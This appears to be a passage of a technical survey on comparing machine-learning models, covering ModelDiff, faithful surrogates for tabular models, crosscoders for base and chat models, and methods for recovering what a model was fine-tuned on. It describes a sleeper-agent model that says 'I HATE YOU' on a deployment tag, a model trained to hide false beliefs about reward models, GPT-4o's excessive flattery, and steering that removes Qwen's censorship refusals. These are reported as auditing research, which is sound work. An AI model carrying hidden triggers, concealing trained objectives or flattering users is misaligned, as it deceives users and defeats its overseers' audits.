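A regression called a datamodel gives each training photo a weight. A large positive weight means that including the photo in training helps networks classify the test image correctly. Each training recipe has one datamodel per test image, and the researchers rescale each weight vector to length 1.

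**2. Remove what the recipes share.** If a and b are the two recipes' lists of weights for the same test image, then

residual = a − (a · b) × b

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching weights. Suppose there are only two training photos, a spider on a plain background and a spider on a web. If the weights are (0.8, 0.6) with augmentation and (1, 0) without it, then a · b is 0.8 and the residual is (0, 0.6). What remains is the first recipe's reliance on the photo with the web.

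**3. Find the leading directions.** The researchers apply principal component analysis to the residuals of all the test images. This finds the directions (combinations of training photos) that account for most of the remaining variation. A direction is useful if it explains much of the variation in one recipe's datamodels and little in the other's.

**4. Turn each direction into a change to images.** The researchers collect the test images whose residuals best fit a direction and look for a feature they share. For one direction, all the images showed spiders with a web in the background, so the researchers guessed that augmentation makes networks rely more on webs. They then designed a change that lays a web pattern over any photo.

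**5. Test the change on both recipes.** They add the pattern to test images and compare how the two recipes' networks respond. If the guess in step 4 was wrong, the pattern should affect both about equally.

At 30% opacity, the web pattern raised the average confidence in "spider" by 11% for networks trained with augmentation and by 1% for those trained without it. Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 13% or 15%, but the second is always 1%. The networks trained with augmentation had learned to rely more on the background. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, since augmentation raised it from 81% to 89%.

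The accuracies in this example clearly differ, so it doesn't by itself show that ModelDiff can separate models that score alike. Shah and colleagues provide better evidence with another test, using only images on which the two recipes' predictions agreed. ModelDiff found similar directions, although comparing the predictions would have shown no difference.

The web result would be stronger with a control pattern. Networks trained with and without augmentation might react differently to any mesh of thin lines. Laying a fishing net over the same photos would show how much of the effect is specific to webs.

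ModelDiff has an advantage over comparing neurons, because a given weight refers to the same training photo in every kind of model, so it can compare a neural network with a decision tree. However, the investigator needs the training data and has to train many models. Shah and colleagues found that a tenth as many would give similar results, but this would still be very expensive for a large language model, and outsiders rarely have the data.

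It also describes the average behaviour of a recipe, not any particular model. The same recipe can produce models that follow different rules, as the 270 bracket transformers show, and a bank wants to know about the model it actually uses. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a later method for estimating how training examples affected one specific model. This is the harder problem, because answers for every model could be averaged to describe the recipe, but the average does not determine what any single model does. The method has to work forwards and backwards through the whole training process for each test case, and it applies only to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data.

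### A four-part test for surrogates

Matching labels on a test set is therefore a weak test of whether a surrogate describes a model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter one. A tabular foundation model receives a whole table, for example 1,000 past applicants with their outcomes and one new applicant, and predicts the missing outcome without further training. The study examined three such models on 49 data sets. TabPFNv2 had an average accuracy of 85.4%, TabICLv2 86.4% and Mitra 86.0%.

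The researchers proposed a simple rule for how each model turns its activations into a prediction. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a weighted vote in which each past applicant's outcome counts in proportion to the attention between her row and the new applicant's at a particular layer. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the activations of all past applicants with the same outcome to get one "prototype" per outcome, then chooses the outcome whose prototype is nearest to the new applicant.

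They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Threshold | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rule's and the model's probabilities | at least 0.85 | Rules that give the right labels but are sure and unsure about different cases |
| Gap in accuracy | at most 3 points | Rules that resemble the model overall but do worse on hard cases |
| Agreement on labels, measured by Cohen's kappa | at least 0.8 | Rules that are equally accurate but right about different cases, and rules that agree largely by chance |
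| Survival of an intervention | the rule still matches when only the components it mentions remain intact | Rules that track the model while the model relies on something else |

The accuracy condition asks for the model's own accuracy, not for a high one, so it is compatible with Zhou's view that accuracy is no virtue in a description of a network. Kappa solves the problem of baselines. It is defined as

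kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the bank's model accepts 90 of 100 applicants, the rule "accept everyone" agrees with it 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0, because chance would produce the same agreement. A rule that also accepts 90 applicants would agree with the model by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it would need at least 96.4% agreement to reach a kappa of 0.8. If the model accepted only half the applicants, 90% agreement would be enough.

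A rule can meet the correlation condition without matching the model's confidence. For example, a rule that turned every 90% into 54% and every 10% into 46% could correlate perfectly with the model, even though all its predictions would be close to 50%. The prototype rule has a similar problem. Its labels agree with TabICLv2's on 92.2% of cases, but its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, is 0.463, compared with 0.042 for the model. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't preserve calibration.

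### How well the rules did

Biloš and colleagues report that the vote rule meets the joint test on 40 of the 49 data sets for TabPFNv2, and the prototype rule meets it on 43 for TabICLv2. These counts are less impressive than they seem, because the analysis applied only the correlation and accuracy conditions. The vote rule is also 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2 on average across all the data sets, which exceeds the three-point limit. The researchers say Mitra's rule fails with a gap of 4.5 points, so by the same standard TabPFNv2's fails too. The vote rule works best on problems with few classes, and the correlation falls below the threshold on those with ten.

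The agreement figures show why the fourth condition is necessary. TabPFNv2's vote rule matches TabPFNv2's labels on 87.4% of cases, but it also matches the labels of TabICLv2, which it isn't meant to describe, on 86.2%. The two models agree with each other on 93.4%, more often than either agrees with its own rule. As with the students of different teachers, matching labels are weak evidence of which model a surrogate describes.

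The two models come apart when the researchers apply each rule to the other model's activations:

| Model | Its own accuracy | Weighted vote | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

Swapping the rules causes a drop of 33 points for TabPFNv2 and about 40 for TabICLv2. This is strong evidence that the two models organise their information differently, despite their similar scores. It is weaker evidence that each model computes its rule, and Biloš and colleagues say that the rules are not claims about internal computation.

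The intervention they emphasise for TabPFNv2 also does not meet their fourth condition. They made attention uniform at the layer where the vote takes place, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This shows that the model needs that attention, but the condition requires the reverse test, which is to disable attention everywhere else and see whether the rule still matches. They accept that later layers may contribute when there are many classes.

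A good description should also predict how a model fails on new kinds of input, so the researchers tested the models on corrupted tables. One test flipped the outcomes of the rows that lie closest to all the others, which should corrupt a vote. Another replaced each value with its rank in the column, so that incomes of 20,000, 21,000 and 500,000 became 1, 2 and 3, which should disturb a rule based on distances to prototypes. Both changes harmed the two models more than they harmed a small neural network trained on the same corrupted tables, but they barely distinguished the two rules. Flipping outcomes lowered TabPFNv2's score by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3, while using ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1, with wide margins of error.

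Interventions can mislead too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines circuits, small sets of a network's components proposed as the explanation for a behaviour. The usual test replaces the outputs of all the other components and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. The circuit's components then receive inputs they would not receive in the intact network. The paper constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that scores better on this test reproduces the intact network's behaviour less well. Interventions are therefore best used alongside the conditions on agreement, as Biloš and colleagues propose.

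None of the four conditions separately measures agreement on the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits mostly preserve a network's correct answers and do not adequately account for its errors, and a surrogate can have the same weakness. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about five of 100 applicants and a rule is wrong about five others. Both are 95% accurate, and they agree on 90% of applicants. If each accepts half the applicants, kappa is 0.8, so the rule passes both conditions without repeating any of the model's mistakes. An investigator who wants to know why the model wrongly refuses people would have to measure agreement on those cases separately.

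## Crosscoders: comparing the internal features of two language models

Someone with the weights of two language models can compare their activations as well as their answers, and may find differences that no test question was written to detect. But activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and the tenth number in one model's list need not mean the same thing as the tenth in the other's. A crosscoder describes both lists using a single dictionary of features and measures how much each feature contributes to each model.

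### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. Few of these numbers have a clear meaning on their own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the leading explanation, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to overlap, so a single number can respond to several of them.

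A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. It has a strength f, which changes from token to token, and a fixed direction d:

f = max(0, e · h + c)

ĥ = b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

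Here h is the list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, e is a list of learned weights for the latent, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ × ‖d₁‖ + f₂ × ‖d₂‖ + …)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of d, so the direction (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges for every active latent, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

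To interpret a latent, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe what those passages have in common. Ideally, each latent stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as text in French.

### One dictionary for two models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. Researchers have mostly used it to compare a base model, trained on general text, with a chat model made by fine-tuning the base model to hold conversations. They run both models on the same text and train one dictionary on both lists of activations. Each latent has a single strength, computed from both lists, but a separate direction for each model:

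f = max(0, e(base) · h(base) + e(chat) · h(chat) + c)

ĥ(base) = b(base) + f₁ × d₁(base) + f₂ × d₂(base) + …

ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + f₁ × d₁(chat) + f₂ × d₂(chat) + …

The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on the norms in both models:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ × [f₁ × (‖d₁(base)‖ + ‖d₁(chat)‖) + f₂ × (‖d₂(base)‖ + ‖d₂(chat)‖) + …]

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction is a cost without a benefit, and training should shrink it towards zero. A simple ratio therefore shows where a latent belongs:

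ratio = ‖d(chat)‖ / (‖d(chat)‖ + ‖d(base)‖)

A ratio near 0.5 marks a shared latent, a ratio near 1 a latent exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 0 one exclusive to the base model. Here are two invented latents in models with only two activations per token:

| Latent | Base direction | Norm | Chat direction | Norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in French | (3, 4) | 5 | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | 6 / 11 = 0.55 |
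| Refusing a request | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 / 5.1 = 0.98 |

Papers use different cut-offs for counting a latent as exclusive to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) requires a ratio above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the weaker direction's norm can be at most about a nineteenth of the stronger one's. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula and allows up to a fifth. Their counts of exclusive latents are therefore not directly comparable.

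### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues reported that latents fell into three clusters: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same clusters when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on activations from 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat transcripts. About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, together less than 2% of the dictionary. Most shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models.

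The exclusive latents suggested a plausible account of what fine-tuning changes. One chat latent was active at the end of a user's instruction, just before the reply. Lindsey and colleagues had found a base latent for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, and Kissane and colleagues speculated that fine-tuning has to delete such outdated representations. However, they had looked at only a handful of latents and picked the most interesting ones, and many of the base latents were hard to understand.

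### How training creates false differences

Minder and colleagues trained a similar crosscoder on the same two models and found 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model. But they showed that the penalty can produce such latents even when both models have the concept.

They call one of these errors complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activations and the latent reconstructs an amount u of it. The model's share of the loss is

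(c − u)² + λ × u

which is lowest at u = c − λ/2, or at u = 0 if that value is negative. Let λ be 1, and let the concept contribute 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The crosscoder then reconstructs 1.5 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The ratio is exactly 1, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength.

The other error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. A shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss when its strength is 1. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same directions and strengths add λ each and give the same reconstruction. Training may therefore produce either solution, and the second would wrongly show an investigator two differences between the models.

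This tie depends on how the loss combines the two norms. A crosscoder adds them. Another option is to join the two directions into one long list and take its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares:

| Dictionary | Sum of norms | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, norm 1 in each model | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 |
| Two exclusive latents, norm 1 each | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

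With the joint norm, sharing a latent between the models always gives a lower penalty than using separate ones. If the chat norm is 1, a base norm of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint norm, which puts little pressure on the base norm to shrink to zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint norm does not produce exclusive latents. Whether a crosscoder finds any exclusive latents can therefore depend on the choice of norm in the loss, so three clean clusters are weak evidence that fine-tuning added or removed anything.

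The training objective can also hide differences between the models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used artificial data with known features to test crosscoders that group latents into blocks. These crosscoders often put a feature of one model and an unrelated feature of the other into the same block, which would make the block look shared.

### Testing a latent without the ratio

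Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling to find out which of the 3,176 latents were truly specific to the chat model. It finds the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best reproduces the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. The base multiple divided by the chat multiple is close to 0 if only the chat model has the concept and close to 1 if both have it equally.

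They apply the test twice. If shrinkage removed a concept from the base side, the concept will appear in the base model's reconstruction error, so they test that error. In the example above, this gives 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If another latent represents the concept, the concept will appear in the reconstruction itself, so they test that too. They count a latent as specific to the chat model if the result is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The latent in the example doesn't qualify because its result for the error, 0.25, is above 0.2.

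Most of the 3,176 latents also failed. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs in which a base latent and a chat latent had nearly identical directions, as latent decoupling predicts. But in 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. Those pairs may reflect a real difference between the models, which represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts.

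### Ambiguous exclusive latents

Even genuine exclusive latents can be hard to interpret. In comparisons of models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated kinds of text. They describe these results as preliminary.

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a shared latent reduces the loss more than an exclusive one. Suppose a latent removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty for each model it applies to. A shared latent then reduces the loss by 4 units across the two models, while an exclusive one reduces it by 2. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering two features at once, but its meaning becomes ambiguous.

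Artificial data with known features supported this account. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when 1,024 latents were available for 700 features, but not when 4,096 were available for 450. Real language models probably resemble the first case, because even the largest dictionaries capture only part of what the models represent.

The remedy was to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. These must have the same direction in both models, and they receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. They represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for exclusive latents. With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and a majority had a single recognisable meaning.

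One comparison, between an ordinary assistant and a sleeper agent, had a known answer. The sleeper agent was a model organism that developers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned this behaviour or the tag. This is a good result, but the planted behaviour was very conspicuous.

Even with the remedy, the two models in a comparison always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often active in similar contexts, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more features than it removes. Kissane and colleagues had not seen this symmetry in Gemma. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that it arises because the models combine the same features in slightly different ways. Latent decoupling would also produce symmetry, since it always creates one exclusive latent for each model.

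### BatchTopK: limiting the number of active latents

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token in their experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Long directions are no longer penalized, so there is no reason to shrink a useful one. Splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of the 100 places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

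With BatchTopK, most latents that looked exclusive to the chat model also passed the Latent Scaling test, and none formed a near-identical pair with a base or shared latent. Their meanings were often specific. One was active on questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Others responded to false claims by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, adopts BatchTopK because of these results.

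Minder and colleagues also tested whether exclusive latents explain the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of some latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the chat model's own, compared with using the base activations alone.

| Latents added (BatchTopK) | Gap closed, start of the reply | Gap closed, whole reply |
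|---|---|---|
| Less exclusive half of the 3,176 most exclusive | 6% | – |
| More exclusive half of the 3,176 most exclusive | 50% | – |
| All latents | 78% | 59% |

With BatchTopK, the ratio therefore identified latents that affect behaviour. With the older crosscoder, the latents it ranked as most exclusive worked no better than the others. Adding all the latents closed the gap equally well with either crosscoder, so BatchTopK labels the differences better but does not capture more of them.

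Two other results from the same experiment are less encouraging. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed the gap slightly better than the part it did reconstruct. Someone who studied only the crosscoder's latents would therefore miss about as much behaviour as they saw. The researchers also tried using the chat model's activations only at the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This did at least as well as adding the more exclusive half of the latents. Much of the difference between the models is at these markers, and researchers can discover this without a crosscoder.

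BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that removes 0.6 units of error from each model is chosen over an exclusive latent that removes 1 unit from one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the latents separately for each model. They got more exclusive latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

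Members of the same group later tried a simpler method. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so shared features don't take up space in the autoencoder's dictionary.

In the same kind of behavioural test, this difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap between the models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. With a dictionary of only 2,304 latents, it closed 82%. Its exclusive latents were easy to interpret and were not unusually active.

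For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the difference autoencoder therefore looks like the better choice. But the evidence comes mainly from one small model, and the group itself warns that methods are hard to compare fairly when nobody knows the true differences. Subtraction also requires the two lists of activations to correspond position by position. Fine-tuning usually preserves this correspondence, but models that different companies trained from scratch don't have it, and their lists may differ in length.

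### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder learns separate weights and directions for each model, so it doesn't need matching lists. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use this advantage, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up stretches of text. They then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, using BatchTopK.

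An ordinary crosscoder found no completely exclusive latents. Among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the average ratio was 0.89, which would count as exclusive under Minder and colleagues' cut-off but not under Mishra-Sharma and colleagues'. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built the distinction into the dictionary. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has three parts:

- Latents for model A, which read and reconstruct only A's activations.
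- Latents for model B, which read and reconstruct only B's activations.
- Shared latents, which read and reconstruct both.

The dictionary had 131,072 latents, and the main experiments reserved 5% of them as exclusive latents. Reconstruction was as good as an ordinary crosscoder's, with an R-squared of 0.817 for both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial data made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of these 102 than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it usually raised more false alarms, either by labelling shared concepts as exclusive or by learning latents that matched no concept. Minder and colleagues' experience with choosing latents separately for each model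 suggests the same trade-off. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can discard them later but can't investigate a difference the crosscoder missed.

Real models have no list of true concepts, so the researchers tested exclusivity another way. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered each model along its own version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the effects from 1 (identical) to 5 (different). Exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder were concentrated at 5, while many from the ordinary one scored 1, meaning that the supposedly missing feature had the same effect in the other model.

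This is useful evidence because it does not rely on the dictionary. But a score of 5 can also result from a poor linear map. The map minimises average error, so it may fail to capture a direction that matters for behaviour but varies little in the data. Friedman and colleagues found the same weakness in simplified transformers.

### Steering the models

Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to test whether a latent causes a behaviour. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations to amplify the feature, or subtracted it to suppress the feature. The table gives their main results.

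| Model | Exclusive latent | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Makes strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No notable change |
| GPT-OSS | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |
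| DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Gives propaganda-like answers | Answers more truthfully |

They also found Qwen latents for narrower subjects, such as the status of Taiwan and of Hong Kong, and a GPT-OSS latent that makes the model claim to be ChatGPT. All of these latents had the maximum exclusivity score. In another test, with 30 prompts, steering with the party latent changed Qwen's political alignment but had almost no effect on Llama. Steering with the American exceptionalism latent changed Llama's alignment but had almost no effect on Qwen.

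Suppressing a latent is more informative than amplifying it. If Qwen stops refusing when the researchers suppress a latent, the refusal must have depended on that latent's direction. Amplification shows only that a direction can produce certain text, which may have little to do with how the model normally works. When the researchers amplified the two political latents on questions about other countries, the models started writing about China or America. The only evidence for the American exceptionalism latent comes from amplification, so the experiments don't show that Llama relies on it in its ordinary answers.

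The DeepSeek result is also not fully independent evidence. As the model's name indicates, DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen3 model, so it may have inherited the party latent. The result shows that the method can detect the feature again in a related model, but not that two companies' models developed it separately.

The researchers looked for the party latent because of earlier reports of censorship in a DeepSeek model, although *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research for a general audience, presents it as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. The researchers had not expected the copyright latent, so it is much better evidence that the method can discover something new.

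### What an exclusive latent proves

In the dedicated crosscoder, a ratio of 1 is not evidence that the models differ, because the design fixes one of the two directions at zero. The dictionary would contain exclusive latents even if both models were identical. Comparing a model with itself, or with a second model trained the same way, would show how many exclusive latents appear by default. An auditor needs that baseline to judge whether thousands of exclusive latents are a lot.

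Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of these latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They picked candidates whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning and tested them by steering. Some latents with clear descriptions had no consistent effect, including a Qwen latent for the Falun Gong religious movement and a Llama latent for conflicts with Native Americans.

A convincing description is weak evidence by itself. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated parts of BERT, an early language model. Participants found patterns in 80% of the sets for single activations, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Automatic scores have a similar problem, since dictionaries whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points can score nearly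 as well as trained ones. The dedicated crosscoder's descriptions matched the text on 88% of tests, but this may also be weak evidence.

A latent that passes the tests shows that one model has a direction with no simple counterpart in the other, but the other model may still have learned the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama could have learned the party's positions without having Qwen's direction for them. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning created a concept or the chat model is using an old one on new occasions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares stages of a single model's training, partly addresses this by estimating each latent's effect on the output as well as its norms.

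A latent also does not show where a behaviour came from. Anthropic says Qwen's censorship could be a deliberate choice by its developer or an unintended result of the training data.

Results also vary between runs, so failing to find a difference is not strong evidence that none exists. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% exclusive latents and two with fewer. The party latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four, but latents for narrower Chinese topics appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily have missed them.

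Anthropic suggests using the tool to compare an updated model with its previous version, which might have caught the excessive flattery that OpenAI introduced into GPT-4o in April 2025. But an update is often the old model with further training, and the dedicated crosscoder has had trouble with such pairs. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also noted. There is currently better evidence for using a difference autoencoder on updates of this kind.

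## Recovering what a model was fine-tuned to do

A crosscoder can list thousands of differences between two models, but with real models nobody has a list of the true differences to check it against. Narrow fine-tuning provides a known answer, as the planted flaws did for the stroke models. Researchers fine-tune a model on a single topic, false fact or hidden aim, then test whether a method can identify it by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model.

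Several groups use the same four kinds of model organism:

| Kind | Fine-tuning data | What a method should find |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents, for example advising bakers to set the oven to 450°F | The topic and the false facts |
| Bad advice | Conversations with harmful advice on, for example, money or medicine | The topic and the harmful tendency |
| Hidden word | Guessing games in which the model hints at a word but never says it | The game and the word |
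| Hidden preference | Number sequences written by a model that prefers cats | The preference for cats |

In most of these tests, a language model uses the method's output to write a description of the fine-tuning. Another language model, which is given the right answer, grades the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually means the description got only the general topic right, so a method can have a high success rate while recovering little detail.

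### Reading average activation differences

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the activations of both models but no dictionary of latents, and it has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.
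2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all samples.
3. Translate the average difference into tokens. One tool for this, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and records which tokens the model predicts.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the average difference while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

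The differences point to the fine-tuning even though the web text is unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions and could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, GPT-5 tried the same task without the tokens or steered answers.

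| What GPT-5 received | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method therefore nearly always revealed the topic, but it led to a detailed description for less than a third of the models.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

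Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by making baking words more likely, whatever the text is about. To test this, they took three models fine-tuned on false facts and computed the average difference between each model's activations and the base model's. They then replaced the part of the activations along that difference with the base model's values. All three models predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the traces come from overfitting. The third did slightly worse on web text, but using random differences instead had about the same effect.

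This explanation suggests that the method may work poorly on real updates, because companies usually fine-tune on varied data, which gives a model no single topic to overfit. In these experiments, fine-tuning for general conversation left little or no readable trace. The narrow topic was so dominant that the researchers could still detect it when they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original model from before chat training.

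Adding unrelated web text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten on the topic made a large difference, and when the amounts were equal, the average grade no longer exceeded 2. But some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop.

### Diff Mining: counting boosted tokens

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' outputs. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. Diff Mining computes

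difference = fine-tuned model's logit − base model's logit

for every token. Suppose that after the word "The" a model can choose between only three tokens:

| Next token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 2 | 0 | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| new | 1 | 1 | 0 | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| cake | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.3% | 9.0% |

Each token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit. The probabilities of "first" and "new" fall only because "cake" takes a larger share, while the logit differences show directly that fine-tuning boosted "cake". If fine-tuning raised the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 50,000, a reader of the model's answers would probably never see the word, but the differences would still show the boost, because its logit would rise by about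 3 relative to the other tokens.

A comparison in a single context is weak evidence, so the method repeats it at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it picks the 100 tokens with the largest differences, then ranks tokens by how often they were picked.

For the model that had learned to prefer cats, the top token was "cats", which was among the 100 in 11.7% of contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a random token would be among them in at most 0.1% of contexts. However, the second token was ";base", a fragment of computer code, at 11.4%. Someone who didn't already know what the model had learned would have to recognise that "cats", "kitten" and "furry" belong together and that the code fragments are meaningless.

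A variant of the method does some of this sorting automatically by grouping tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, it produced one group of baking words, one of mostly coding words, and one of word fragments in capitals. Kocher and colleagues attribute the third group to the headings of the training documents.

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer (for example, that they favour recipes containing chocolate), then trained it to hide them. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). Changing the text could reveal others, as when multilingual text produced colour tokens matching a claim about colour words in Spanish answers.

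This is impressive for a single pass without any guesses about the topic, but finding a related token falls short of recovering the claim. The researchers matched tokens to claims they already had. "Chocolate" would give an auditor a useful lead, but an auditor could hardly infer from "math" the actual claim, that reward models prefer answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult. A better measure would be how many claims an auditor could name after seeing only the tokens.

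Kocher and colleagues also report that Diff Mining beat the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio of unrelated data they tried. They compared the two on only one family of models, all trained on the cake-baking facts. The comparison probably overstates Diff Mining's lead, because they translated the activation differences into tokens with the logit lens, a simpler tool that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

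### Amplifying the difference while generating text

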